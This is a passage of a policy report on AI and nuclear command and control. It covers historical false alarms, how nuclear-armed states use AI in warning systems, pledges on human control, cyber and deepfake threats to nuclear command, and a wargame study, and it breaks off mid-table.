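In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) write that AI could give leaders either more or less time to decide. It could shorten the time by helping engineers build faster weapons or attackers fire from closer. It could also speed up a rival's reactions. In the first two minutes of the June 1980 false alarms, American bomber crews were ordered to start their engines. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see such an alert and respond with their own, a US official could not rule it out and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. If AI lets each side detect the other's precautions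 almost immediately, both could raise their readiness before the side with the false alarm has time to cancel it, and each would then have more reason to believe the next warning.

Commanders may also use the minutes they save to decide earlier, with fewer telephone calls and fewer people involved. Podvig lists the poor reliability of Soviet warning systems among the things that reduced the danger, because operators expected errors and treated alarms with suspicion. A more reliable system could weaken that habit. Suppose officers mistake one false alarm in 1,000 for a real attack when alarms are common, but one in 100 when alarms are rare and they trust the system. Cutting false alarms tenfold would then not change the number of these mistakes. Experiments would be needed to find out whether officers would become that much less careful.

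This is a reason to use AI first to look for evidence *against* an attack, such as a radar that detects no missiles or a forgotten notice of a planned launch. If the system finds none, the officers are no worse off, as long as they do not treat this as confirmation of an attack.

### No attacks to learn from

Machine learning systems usually need many examples of what they have to recognise, but no warning system has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack. Militaries do have plenty of data on missile tests, as well as data on natural events that resemble launches. The American satellites already worked by comparing new infrared signals with those of known Soviet missiles.

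A program that always answered "no attack" would therefore have been right about every alarm in history, but it would be useless. Accuracy on past alarms cannot show whether a system would recognise a real attack, including one that began in an unexpected way.

Simulated attacks, like simulated first strikes, can include only what their designers thought of. Messmer adds that data from a crisis will differ from peacetime data. Rivals may move their forces, jam sensors and cancel exercises, which could make familiar signals look strange. A system that has worked well for years in peacetime may do much worse in a crisis.

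Even the false-alarm rate is slow to measure. To be 95 per cent confident that a system gives fewer than one false alarm in 1,000 days, its operators would need about 3,000 days, or eight years, without one. For fewer than one in 10,000 days, they would need about 82 years. They could replay old sensor data to save time, but that would test the system only against causes of error that had already occurred. Each important software update also partly restarts the count.

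### How close these cases came to war

Experts disagree about how dangerous the false alarms were. After the 1980 errors, Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had been nowhere near starting a nuclear war. Brown took much the same view of the 1979 alarm, though after the 1980 errors he told Carter that the situation was "very serious". The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive discusses, thinks officials were complacent. He argues that commanders might have gone further if an alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. He also objects to blaming a chip for what was partly an organisational failure. Before the 1979 alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors refused for lack of money.

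Accounts of the Norwegian rocket differ even more. EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, says Russia almost launched a nuclear attack. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase. Podvig doubts this, citing evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch. The Russian military insisted that the system had worked as intended, but Russia has never officially disclosed the details, as PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* points out.

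Basic facts about the better-documented American cases are also in dispute. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert in November 1979, but Brown denied in his memo that any nuclear forces did. In a famous story, Brzezinski was woken at three in the morning and was about to call the president when he learned that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 1980. June fits better because Hart and Goldwater put that alarm at 2:26 a.m.

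The Soviet record is thinner, with almost no documents, and relies heavily on memoirs and interviews. Podvig is still fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known. He may be right, but the American record is a reason for caution. The public learned only in 2012 of a third American false alert in the spring of 1980. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false messages caused by its computers and communications equipment, which its spokesmen thought happened two or three times a year.

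There are also too few cases to settle the argument statistically. If ten serious false alarms had passed without war, that would be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a chance of war per alarm as high as 26 per cent or close to zero. The sample is also biased, because a false alarm that led to full-scale nuclear war might have left no historians to record it. The record is therefore better evidence of how people catch errors than of how often they would fail to.

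## What nuclear-armed states are doing with AI in command systems

American early warning has been partly automatic since the 1950s, when the SAGE air-defence network began using large computers to process radar data. By the 1970s, according to *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), software was picking out the heat of missile motors in satellite data. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the present US systems for detecting and tracking launches as semi-automated.

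Whether nuclear command systems already contain AI depends on how AI is defined. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) counts programs that follow fixed rules as AI, and concludes that AI has been part of nuclear operations for decades. In September 2025 Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Project Maven, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications systems. The two accounts are compatible if Shanahan means newer kinds of AI in roles close to the launch decision.

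The table sorts the possible uses by their distance from that decision. The risk ratings follow Hays, who offers them as illustrations.

| Use | What AI would do | Public evidence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and training | Predict equipment faults, run simulators | Existing use | Low |
| Intelligence sorting | Select the images and reports that analysts see | Common in US conventional operations, which can feed nuclear assessments | Medium |
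| Warning | Combine sensor data and filter out false signals | Existing use in the United States, with officers judging the result | High if leaders act on a model they cannot check |
| Option planning | Propose targets, predict a rival's reaction | US commanders are interested, but none has confirmed using it for nuclear plans | Medium for targeting, high for crisis advice that leaders treat as authoritative |
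| Launch authority | Order a strike without human approval | No state admits to it | High |

Warning can be as dangerous as option planning, even though it is further from the launch decision. Under a launch-on-warning policy, a leader who accepts that an attack is under way may feel that the decision is already made.

### The United States

The United States is replacing its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, which it designed largely in the 1960s. Many of the parts are analogue, and the Air Force alone owns more than 100 of the separate systems that make up NC3. Digital replacements make AI easier to add, but they also give hackers more to attack.

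The clearest existing use is in warning. NORAD's Pathfinder program combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Previously the data stayed in separate systems, so nobody saw all of it together. The Missile Defense Agency has also experimented with algorithms that distinguish missile trajectories in cluttered data.

Military leaders have become more willing to discuss AI. Mishra and Reiner note that the US government's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention AI. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". A year later his successor called AI "integral" to the command's mission, in a statement quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear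 War* (2026).

These statements are weaker evidence of new nuclear uses than they sound. Cotton was asking for more data scientists, and his successor was describing the analysis of large amounts of data, which might have nothing to do with a launch decision. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) think the Pentagon is clearly giving nuclear uses lower priority than intelligence analysis, planning and office work. Their nuclear example is cybersecurity for NC3. Hays finds no explicit US decision to put AI into NC3's critical decision points.

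Handing the launch decision to AI would also require the United States to redesign much of its command system. The president has to prove his identity with a code before ordering a strike. Officers then turn the order into an encrypted message, and missile crews check it before two people act together to launch. Most weapons also have electronic locks. An AI system could influence a president's beliefs without changing any of these steps.

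### Russia and Perimeter

Russia inherited Perimeter, known in the West as the "Dead Hand", a Soviet system for ordering retaliation after an attack has killed the country's leaders. It entered service in 1985. Its main components are command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast launch orders in flight to the surviving missiles below.

According to former Soviet officers and designers, leaders would activate Perimeter in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the military leadership, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch the command rockets. The designers considered a version without a crew, but by these accounts the Soviet Union never adopted it.

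Perimeter's existence is well established. Soviet engineers tested a command rocket in 1984, and in 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said the system was on duty. It is much less clear how far Russia has modernised it, when it is active, or how free the crew is to refuse to launch. No public evidence shows that it uses machine learning, and it would not need to, since a few fixed rules are enough to check for explosions and lost communications.

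Perimeter may reduce the pressure to launch on warning. Leaders who trust it can wait to see whether an alarm is real, because retaliation does not depend on their survival. But its sensors and communications could fail together during a crisis, leaving the crew as the last check.

Russia also benefits from keeping its rivals unsure. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who responded by announcing that he had repositioned two submarines. Schwartz and Horowitz argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. If so, a state might want its system to look more automatic than it is. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* calls it unlikely that any government will actually delegate a launch to machines. Both could be right, because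 hinting at automation is easier and safer than relying on it.

### China and the other nuclear-armed states

Most of the evidence on China concerns things satellites can photograph, such as silos and large radars. This evidence is consistent with the US assessment that China is building a launch-on-warning posture, but it does not show what software analyses the warning data. Few of China's warheads are deployed, which suggests that China could not yet launch most of its force within minutes.

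China has a reason to want AI in its warning system. The system is new, and its officers have had less time than American or Russian ones to learn what false alarms look like. But a machine-learning model would have a similar problem, because a new system has recorded few false alarms to train it on.

Britain has solved the same problem as Perimeter, but without automation. Each prime minister writes "letters of last resort" with instructions for submarine commanders who lose all contact with the government. In its 2022 defence AI strategy, Britain also promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", whatever AI its strategic systems use. This wording does not rule out AI in supporting roles. France has made a similar commitment jointly with Britain and the United States, but has published little about its software.

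Even less information is public about India and Pakistan. Missiles could travel between them in minutes, so both have reason to want faster warning. But India has few deployed warheads and Pakistan has none. As long as crews have to fit warheads to missiles before a launch, AI that provides warning a few minutes sooner would do little to speed up either state's retaliation. This would change if they kept more weapons ready to fire.

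Under North Korea's 2022 nuclear law, the country's forces will strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers their command system. This wording could equally describe a machine or standing orders to officers. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

Comparisons between these countries are therefore unreliable. The United States may appear most enthusiastic about AI partly because its commanders testify in public and ask Congress for money.

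### What commanders believe

Shanahan argued in a September 2026 speech, *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, that the greatest danger may come from AI speeding up decisions, shaping what commanders believe and increasingly acting on their behalf, rather than from giving AI authority over nuclear weapons. Slovic and Lin (2026) add in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could amplify leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information.

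Much of this influence could come from outside NC3. Suppose image-recognition software in a conventional surveillance system mistakes several lorries for mobile launchers. An analyst then uses a language model to summarise the day's reports, and the summary includes a claim that the rival is dispersing its missiles. When the claim reaches the president, nobody in the room may know that it began with a software error.

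The same error can also look like independent confirmation when several reports repeat it. Suppose a president thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a rival is preparing to attack, and then receives three reports, each ten times as likely to appear if the rival is preparing as if it is not. The chance rises to about 91 per cent if the reports are independent, but only to about 9 per cent if all three repeat the output of one AI system, because they then count as a single report. A president who does not know where the reports came from cannot tell which figure is right.

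Combining data can also hide useful contradictions. A program that merged the data into one consistent picture might have removed the mismatched numbers that helped officers reject the false alarm of June 1980. Pathfinder and similar systems would be safer if officers could still see where their sources conflict.

Shanahan warns about plausible mechanisms, but there is no public case in which AI misled a government about a nuclear attack. AI could also correct leaders' false beliefs. Hays thinks clearer warning data could leave time for longer discussions among more people. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) criticizes writing on the subject for being mostly negative and covering only a small part of what analysts should consider. But a government that does not track where its assessments use AI will struggle to tell whether AI is helping or hurting.

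### The pledges on human control

Governments have made several commitments to human control, but they differ in what they cover and none is a treaty.

| Commitment | Main wording or content | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Policy statement in a UN working paper |
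| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Nonbinding statement after a meeting |
| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" | Law, but only a statement of policy |
| UN General Assembly, late 2025 | Calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI | Nonbinding resolution |
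| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Spoken account by a US minister |

The 2022 commitment is the broadest on nuclear weapons because it includes actions that *inform* a decision. It could therefore apply to warning and intelligence, although it does not mention AI or say which actions are "critical". The 2024 Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision itself. A president who ordered a strike solely because an AI system reported an attack would comply with the 2024 statement, but arguably not with the 2022 commitment. Russia is not a party to either.

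An early draft of a US declaration on military AI contained nearly the same language as the 2022 commitment. Shanahan points out that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

More than 100 states voted for the General Assembly resolution, while the United States and Russia voted against it. The United States opposed this wider statement on the subject without withdrawing its earlier promises of human control.

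The Trump–Xi understanding is known from an interview with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that the written statements released after the talks did not mention the agreement. According to Bessent, it covers all major military operations, which makes it wider than the 2024 statement. But it sets a lower standard, because an officer who approves every AI recommendation without reading it is "involved" but not in control.

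Congress is considering a firmer rule. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the draft would still allow AI in nuclear targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate text would pass.

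Senator Elissa Slotkin had already proposed a similar launch ban in March. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argues that some decisions are too consequential for machines, however good they become. On 5 June, Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid use of AI and to revise its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, according to Small Wars Journal.

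A launch ban would still be useful, because it would stop a future government from quietly changing the present policy. But as an article in War on the Rocks argues, keeping AI from taking control of nuclear weapons does little to prevent an unintended launch by people.

### Defining a human in the loop

The usual promise is to keep "a human in the loop", meaning that a process can't continue without a person's approval. This is easy to define for turning a launch key but much harder for making a judgement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* asks what would count as meaningful control if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments or need AI to keep up.

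If a president has five minutes to decide and officers need eight minutes to check an AI assessment against the original sensor data, the president can reject the assessment but cannot find out in time whether it is correct. A useful definition of human control would require that officers be able to finish the check before the president has to decide.

Hays warns that nominal oversight often fails under time pressure and automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. He cites the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew mistook it for an attacking fighter. The case is better evidence about time pressure than about automation bias, because the ship's computer correctly showed the airliner climbing while members of the crew reported that it was descending.

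Several proposals would turn the general promise into specific rules. The Senate draft would require that operators can supervise military AI systems, stop them, and take manual control. The systems would have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a database of failures and near misses. Hays recommends independent audits, red-team testing, and displays that show leaders several options and their drawbacks instead of a single option to approve or reject. Shanahan would require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

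Carrying out these rules would take staff and money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes that Strategic Command and four other government bodies write a common standard for judging the risks of integrating AI. Under the Senate draft, the Pentagon's operational testing office would check that AI systems work in realistic conditions. However, Liang reports that the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

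Exercises could test whether officers' oversight of AI works. Airport security agencies insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them, and a nuclear command could insert false AI assessments into its exercises. It would need about 300 such tests without a miss to be 95 per cent confident that officers miss fewer than one in 100. Officers might still be less careful in a real crisis, or after the AI has been reliable for months, than they are in an exercise.

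### Checking another state's promise

Verifying human control in another country is harder still. A program that waits for human approval can run on the same computers as one that does not, and the country could change the software after inspectors leave. Russia could replace the crew in Perimeter's bunker with software without changing anything a satellite could photograph.

Detailed inspections would also expose secrets. To prove that people control every critical step, a state might have to reveal who can give orders, how its forces authenticate those orders, and how warning data reach its leaders. A rival could use this information to plan an attack on the command system. A state that fears for its second-strike capability would have the most reason to refuse inspections.

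Governments could still exchange descriptions of their procedures, or demonstrate that a launch requires two people. These steps would make their promises more specific, and a government would suffer politically if a defector or leak exposed its description as false. But a demonstration would show only how the system worked that day, and little about the intelligence software that shaped the leader's decision beforehand.

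## Cyber intrusion and deepfakes aimed at nuclear command: incidents and tests

A rival could interfere with the information and orders that pass through a nuclear command system by breaking into its computers or sending false material to the people who use them. That material now includes deepfakes, which are AI-made videos, images or voices that imitate real people. Auditors have found many weak points in US weapon systems, and hoaxes have fooled presidents and ministers during crises. No intruder or deepfake is known to have changed a decision about using nuclear weapons.

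### What an intruder might want

An intruder might want to spy, delay, blind or forge. Each can have a limited purpose, but each would also help an attacker carry out a disarming first strike.

| Aim | What the intruder does | A limited purpose | Why it may look like preparation for attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spy | Reads plans, locations or readiness reports | Checking that the rival is not about to attack | The same information would serve as a target list |
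| Delay | Slows messages between leaders and forces | Slowing conventional forces that use the same links | Missiles could land before the order to retaliate goes out |
| Blind | Hides or disables what sensors report | Protecting aircraft in a conventional war | A first strike works best if nobody sees the launch |
| Forge | Inserts false warnings or orders | Making officers distrust their own system | A false order to stand down could hold back retaliation |

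Spying can make war less likely, because a government that sees its rival's forces idle has less reason to fear them. But the victim of a cyber intrusion cannot easily tell whether its purpose is spying or sabotage. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats*, a cyberattack on missile systems would almost certainly require breaking in beforehand. A saboteur might therefore behave like a spy for years, and the intruding government may not have decided how it will use the access.

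Systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces make this worse. The American infrared satellites that would report a nuclear attack also detect conventional missiles, and in January 2020 they helped warn US troops in Iraq of an Iranian strike. China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead. If US hackers searched for conventional DF-26s during a war over Taiwan, they might end up in a network that also carries nuclear orders. Chinese officers who found them could not tell whether the hackers were after the conventional missiles or the nuclear ones.

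The victim's own search can add to the alarm. Suppose a rival has been spying on a network from 20 places for years, and routine checks find one of them a year. In a crisis, the victim searches harder and finds five in a week. This looks like a sudden wave of intrusions, even though the rival has done nothing new. AI tools that find intruders faster could have the same effect if a government first used them widely during a crisis.

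According to the Arms Control Association article, Russia is acutely worried about cyber interference, and China is especially exposed because its arsenal is small. In the article's worst case, a state disables a rival's weapons and coerces the rival while they are disabled. That would be a huge gamble, since a routine software update could remove the intruder's access without the intruder knowing. Fear of such an attack might be enough to make a state loosen its control over launches. One wargame has tested how people respond to cyber weaknesses in nuclear command.

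### Audits of US weapon systems

The best public evidence of weakness comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. Its report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed security tests that the Pentagon ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapons in development. It found that testers took control of systems with fairly simple tools and mostly went unnoticed, once for several weeks. In one case quoted in Federal Times' *Are Pentagon weapons systems vulnerable to cyberattacks?*, two testers got into a system within an hour and controlled it fully within a day.

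For nuclear command, the most worrying part of these tests is how the operators reacted. One test team imitated an attack by rebooting a system, and the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed anyway. Another system's intrusion alarm was always red, so its users had learned to ignore it. Operators like these could miss a real attack, whereas the false alarms of the Cold War raised the fear that officers would mistake a fault for an attack.

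GAO did not name the weapons in its study, but *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing* (Borja, 2020) reports that GAO confirmed the study included nuclear weapon systems. Some programme officials objected that testers had inside information a real attacker would lack, but one team had only 41 hours, while a determined enemy could spend years. The rules of one test also barred the team from attacking through classified networks, so the audit provides little evidence of how well those networks keep intruders out.

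The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, lists 6 of the 12 systems assessed that year as survivable, meaning able to withstand enemy action, compared with 40 of 132 over the previous nine years. Cyber weaknesses were the main reason the others fell short. The improvement may be real, but with only 12 systems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21 to 79 per cent. Staff cuts since May 2025 also limit how deeply the office can examine weapons, according to a GAO finding quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

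Auditors have published much less about nuclear command itself. President Obama ordered a cyber review of the land-based missiles in 2010, and Borja notes that its conclusions remain classified. In 2013 a Pentagon advisory board reported that nobody had done a full cyber inspection of the rest of the arsenal. In January 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general announced an *Audit of Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Cybersecurity*, which focuses on the high-risk systems. The public may not see much of it, because the same office did not release any of its 2025 evaluation of whether leaders could still command nuclear forces after an attack.

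### The loss of contact with 50 missiles

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles for about 45 minutes. The missiles made up a ninth of the US land-based force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010). An officer phoned a support centre and said the crews had no idea what was happening, according to VICE's *The Plan to Make America's Nukes Great Again Could Go Horribly Wrong*. The Air Force could tell that the missiles were still in their silos, but not whether someone had hijacked them.

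The loss of contact was accidental. VICE News traces it to a loose circuit card. In *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*, Cronk (2010) quotes an Air Force spokesman who explained that one launch control centre had been transmitting in the wrong time slot. Each centre normally controls about ten missiles, and any centre can take over the missiles of another that fails. This protects the squadron if a centre stops transmitting, but the faulty centre kept transmitting at the wrong times on the shared network, so all the centres lost contact together.

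Accounts differ on how much this mattered. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2017) that the crews could neither have fired the missiles on the president's orders nor noticed an enemy trying to launch them. The Air Force said at the time that backup systems, including an airborne control centre, could have fired them. Both accounts could be accurate, because the underground crews had lost control but an aircraft could have taken over. The Air Force had not activated the backups because the country was not on high alert.

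Ruling out sabotage took several hours, much longer than restoring contact, because security forces had to inspect all 50 sites. The delay was harmless in October 2010, but in a crisis with Russia the president would have spent those hours not knowing whether the outage was the start of an attack.

### What isolation and redundancy protect

Isolating a network from the internet keeps out intruders who have no other way in, but it does less against insiders, tampered equipment or unknown connections. The Stuxnet software damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control network was isolated. Blair also reported, in a passage reprinted in Hot Air's *Why our nuclear weapons can be hacked* (2017), that the Pentagon discovered in the mid-1990s that outsiders could have taken control of a radio transmitter in Maine that sends launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The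 navy then redesigned the procedures crews use to accept such orders. Blair learned of this from interviews with military officials, and little public documentation exists to check it against.

Redundant communication channels mainly protect the ability to retaliate. A president's order can reach missile crews by telephone, satellite or radio. If crews act on a message from any one of these channels, an intruder has to block all three to stop a genuine order, but needs to corrupt only one to send a false order. If crews require matching messages from two channels, forging an order is harder, but blocking two channels is enough to stop a genuine one.

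Codes ease this trade-off because a forged order also needs valid codes. Borja reports that the president's authorisation code allegedly exists only in physical form, so an intruder could not copy it from a computer. Forging a launch order therefore looks much harder than delaying one or corrupting the information leaders rely on.

### AI and computer security in late 2026

AI has made it much easier to find flaws in software. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled.

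In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so users will have to move to different algorithms. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and see no immediate threat to the public. They said the findings do not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics.

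Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had told the owners of US national security systems to speed up their move to those standards, in an advisory reproduced in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. National security systems include the networks that command military forces, so the advice presumably covers nuclear command. The advisory does not show whether nuclear command uses any of the affected algorithms. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed on the discovery and advised people to assume that it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. These are public-key methods, which let two parties set up a secure link without first sharing a secret. A nuclear command can give its crews secret keys in advance, and the NSA also has classified algorithms.

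The count of vulnerabilities covers flaws that people have reported in known products, so it is no better as a guide to classified networks. It still has some relevance, because GAO found that many weapon systems contain commercial and open-source software and inherit its flaws.

If the new weaknesses do reach military networks, they may help spies first. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of decrypting them later. A state that could read years of a rival's messages might learn how the rival's submarines patrol or where its launchers are hidden, without the rival noticing. Winter-Levy considers this kind of hidden gain from existing data the most dangerous. Changing algorithms protects only future messages, so the rival would also have to change its patrols and hiding places.

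Defenders can use the same AI tools. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. The owners of a nuclear command system have an advantage in finding them because they hold the source code, which an outsider would first have to steal.

AI could find a flaw in an afternoon that takes crews half a year to remove. Borja describes missile upgrades that the Air Force plans weeks to months ahead, partly because another missile may have to cover the targets during the work. The best time to look for flaws is during design, when they are easiest to fix, and the United States is now replacing both its land-based missiles and much of its command system.

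### Hoaxes and who believed them

A forger can deceive the public, a leader's advisers, the leader or the warning sensors. The public is the easiest target because most people cannot check what they see. Leaders and advisers can check by telephoning someone who knows, if they think to do so. The table includes two older-style telephone hoaxes because they reached more senior people than any known deepfake has.

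| Case | False message | Who believed it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, November 2008 | Telephone threat from a man posing as India's foreign minister | Pakistan's president and military | About a day |
| Hawaii, January 2018 | Official phone alert of an incoming missile | Many residents | Up to 38 minutes |
| Ukraine, March 2022 | Deepfake of President Zelensky telling troops to surrender | Apparently very few people | Minutes to hours |
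| Poland, November 2022 | Caller posing as France's president | Poland's president | About 7 minutes |
| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | Deepfake of a Pakistani general, false battle reports, a fake newspaper page | Much of the public, journalists and one senior minister | Hours to days |

Hawaii's false missile alert is close to a natural experiment. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, when relations with North Korea were very tense, an official system warned the whole state of an incoming missile. An employee had sent the alert during a drill and later said he had believed the attack was real. Within about three minutes, state officials had confirmed with US Pacific Command that there was no launch. They posted a denial online after 13 minutes but took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones.

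The message frightened residents for half an hour, but it did not mislead the people who would have advised the president, because the military had its own sensors. North Korean officers had much less information. If they had seen Americans taking shelter, they might have concluded that the United States was about to attack and that it expected retaliation.

Hackers placed the Zelensky deepfake on a Ukrainian news site, but no Ukrainian unit is known to have surrendered because of it. It failed because the face and voice were unconvincing, the government had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might be released, and Zelensky posted a reply the day it appeared. A better fake, released while the real president was out of contact, would be harder to counter.

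The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the most relevant case because both countries have nuclear weapons. India struck Pakistan on 7 May after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, and a ceasefire followed on 10 May. According to Perry World House, the conflict quickly escalated to airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. In one deepfake, Pakistan's military spokesman seemed to admit the loss of two jets. Hundreds of thousands of people viewed it, and several Indian outlets repeated it before fact-checkers exposed it. Indian television channels also falsely reported that the Indian navy had attacked Karachi. The Karachi port authority's account on X announced heavy damage, and the authority then blamed hackers for the post.

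Days after the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that a British newspaper had praised his country's air force on its front page, but the page was fake. Although his mistake was harmless, it shows that forged material can get from social media to a senior minister without anyone stopping it.

Governments could check most of the false battle reports, since Indian commanders knew where their ships were and Pakistani commanders could look at the port. A rumour that India had hit a nuclear weapons store at Kirana Hills and caused a radiation leak was harder to dismiss. India denied striking the site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said it knew of no leak, but both statements came after the ceasefire. A fake about what a rival is about to do would be even harder to dismiss, because only the rival knows its own plans.

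### Could a deepfake move a nuclear decision?

No deepfake is known to have done so, and convincing fakes have been cheap to make for only a few years. Older hoaxes are more troubling. In 2008, two days after the terrorist attack on Mumbai began, a man posing as the Indian foreign minister phoned Pakistan's president and threatened war. The newspaper Dawn later reported that Pakistan put its air force on high alert for about 24 hours. The US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, reached the real minister, who had made no such call.

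In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister read a fake article in which an Israeli politician threatened to destroy his country, and he reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. In 2022 two Russian pranksters reached President Duda of Poland by phone, hours after a missile had killed two people in his country. Believing he was speaking to the French president, Duda said he did not want a war with Russia. Neither hoax required AI, but AI now lets anyone make a passable copy of a leader's voice. Calling back on a known number would have exposed the pranksters, and it would work equally well against a deepfake.

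Deceiving the warning sensors would require far more access, and no outsider is publicly known to have done it. To make the simulated attack that appeared on NORAD's screens in 1979 convincing, a forger would also have had to corrupt the satellite and radar data separately and consistently.

A deepfake alone would therefore be unlikely to cause a launch. It could do more harm by changing what leaders expect. If a fake speech persuaded them that a rival had decided on war, they might mistake a routine false alarm for a real attack. Officials and fact-checkers exposed most of these hoaxes within hours, but a leader has only minutes to respond to a missile warning.

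Leaders who follow television and social media themselves run a greater risk, because they may see a fake before an adviser has checked it. In August 2025, posts by Medvedev led Trump to announce that he had moved two submarines. The posts were genuine, but a good forgery might have drawn the same response.

Advisers also depend on open sources. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) reports that hackers broke into an unclassified US system for open-source intelligence in November 2026. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites a source who said the incident did not affect classified systems. Forged material planted in such a system would reach analysts through a channel they trust.

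Familiarity with deepfakes may make people harder to fool, but it also makes them more likely to reject genuine evidence. If a rival's leader appeared in a genuine video during a crisis to deny that an attack was coming, officials who had spent the week exposing fakes might not believe it.

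## Experiments and wargames with people

The danger from a hacked command system or a mistaken AI depends on how people respond. Researchers have studied these responses with surveys, in which people answer alone, and with wargames, in which teams play a government for several hours. The best studies randomly assign people to groups and change one fact between the groups, so that fact probably explains any large difference in behaviour.

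### A cyber weapon against nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes the largest wargame on the subject, which had 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had taken over a disputed region. In a second, worse crisis, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

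Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, though for an unknown length of time. Others learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them, and the remaining teams were in both positions or neither. The results suggest that being vulnerable to the weapon was not the main danger, although many theorists had expected it to be, because a government that fears losing its nuclear weapons might use them first.

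| Team's position | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Cyberattack on nuclear command, second crisis | Nuclear use, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
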